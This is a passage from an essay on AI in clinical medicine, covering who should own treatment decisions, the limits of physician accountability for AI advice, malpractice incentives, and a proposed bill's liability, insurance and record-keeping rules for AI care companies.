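AI may also be able to weigh the man's circumstances, since doctors using GPT-4 in the trial of management decisions scored no better than the model alone. He is the one who may die or become incontinent, and he already has the right to refuse either treatment. So the example supports the claim that a human must own the decision, but that human is the patient rather than the physician.

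A doctor can take responsibility for a recommendation. A doctor who recommended surgery can explain why, apologise if it goes badly, and lose a licence if the recommendation was reckless. An AI cannot feel shame and has no career to lose. Some patients will want a person to stand behind the advice, and they are entitled to that preference even if the AI is more accurate. Others may prefer more accurate advice, or an appointment they can get today. Accountability is therefore a good reason to offer every patient a human doctor, but a weaker reason to require one for patients who don't want one.

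Clinicians can also be responsible for decisions without approving each one. Those in the Stanford insulin trial could reasonably answer for the dosing rules they had chosen, even though they did not review each dose change. This is harder with an LLM, because nobody can read its rules beforehand as they could the insulin protocol. A clinician could still answer for which patients it treats, when it must request human input and whether anyone checks the results.

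### Whether the doctor can carry the liability

In an interview in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls a question about blame from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford: if an AI has been right the last 20 times and the doctor has learned to trust it, is it fair to sue the doctor when the AI is wrong?

Twenty right answers in a row are weaker evidence of an AI's reliability than they seem. An AI that is wrong in one case out of 20 still has about a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right. A doctor who relaxes after such a run is making a very natural mistake, and a hospital that relies on doctors not to make it has designed its system badly.

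Malpractice law may also lead doctors to make worse decisions. Anderson, the insurer, says that a doctor who departs from the standard of care on an AI's advice, and gets a bad result, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, nobody sues. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment that works for 90 of every 100 patients, when the usual one works for 80. A doctor who follows the AI has 10 patients with bad results, any of whom could sue, while one who keeps to the usual treatment has 20 but a good defence against them all.

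Even a doctor with no aversion to algorithms may reject good advice from an AI to avoid being sued. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain the results of trials with written cases, where no real patient could sue, but it could make the problem worse in real clinics. If AI becomes the standard of care, the incentive will reverse. Doctors will then be safest from lawsuits if they accept everything the AI recommends, and their review will correct almost nothing.

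A doctor who cannot improve on the AI cannot fairly be held liable for its hidden mistakes. If a laboratory reports the wrong potassium level and nothing about the patient looks odd, the laboratory is normally to blame, not the doctor who relied on the result. A doctor using AI can fairly be held responsible for overruling it without good reason, failing to pass on a fact, or missing an error that any competent colleague would have noticed.

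The AMA's liability policy leads to much the same result, because it ties liability to the ability to prevent harm. This complicates one of the AMA's main arguments for putting a physician in charge, that somebody must be accountable. If the physician cannot catch the AI's mistakes, the policy moves most of the liability to the developer and the hospital, and the physician's signature adds little accountability. If the physician can catch them, the case for review depends on whether it improves accuracy, which experiments can test.

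The Cicero bill would make the company liable for what its AI does. Each company would have to appoint a physician as medical director, but the director would not automatically be liable. Bihorac objects that a physician's licence binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, whereas the bill's licence would bind a company and protect the only physician involved. The director is less protected than she suggests, because the bill rules out only automatic liability, and a director who ignored warnings might still be at fault. It makes sense not to blame one physician for thousands of consultations they never saw.

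A more practical concern is that the company may not have enough money to compensate the patients its AI harms. The bill suggests malpractice cover of $1 million per case and $3 million in total, about what a single specialist might carry, although it tells companies to allow for the number of patients they treat. A fault in a widely used AI could reach far beyond one doctor's patients and harm hundreds of people before anyone noticed, and three claims at the $1 million limit would exhaust the cover.

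During the provisional period, the bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering, except in cases such as gross negligence. Damages for lost wages and medical costs would stay uncapped, so the cap would limit compensation most for people without earnings, including many retired patients.

A patient who sued would need to find out why the AI decided as it did. The bill requires companies to keep a record of each version's decision logic for two years, but exempts parts the company cannot access, such as a general-purpose LLM rented from another firm. In those systems, the LLM would probably make most of the clinical decisions. The company's insurance must last a year longer than the patient's time limit for suing, so in a state with a limit of two years or more, the insurance would outlast the records.
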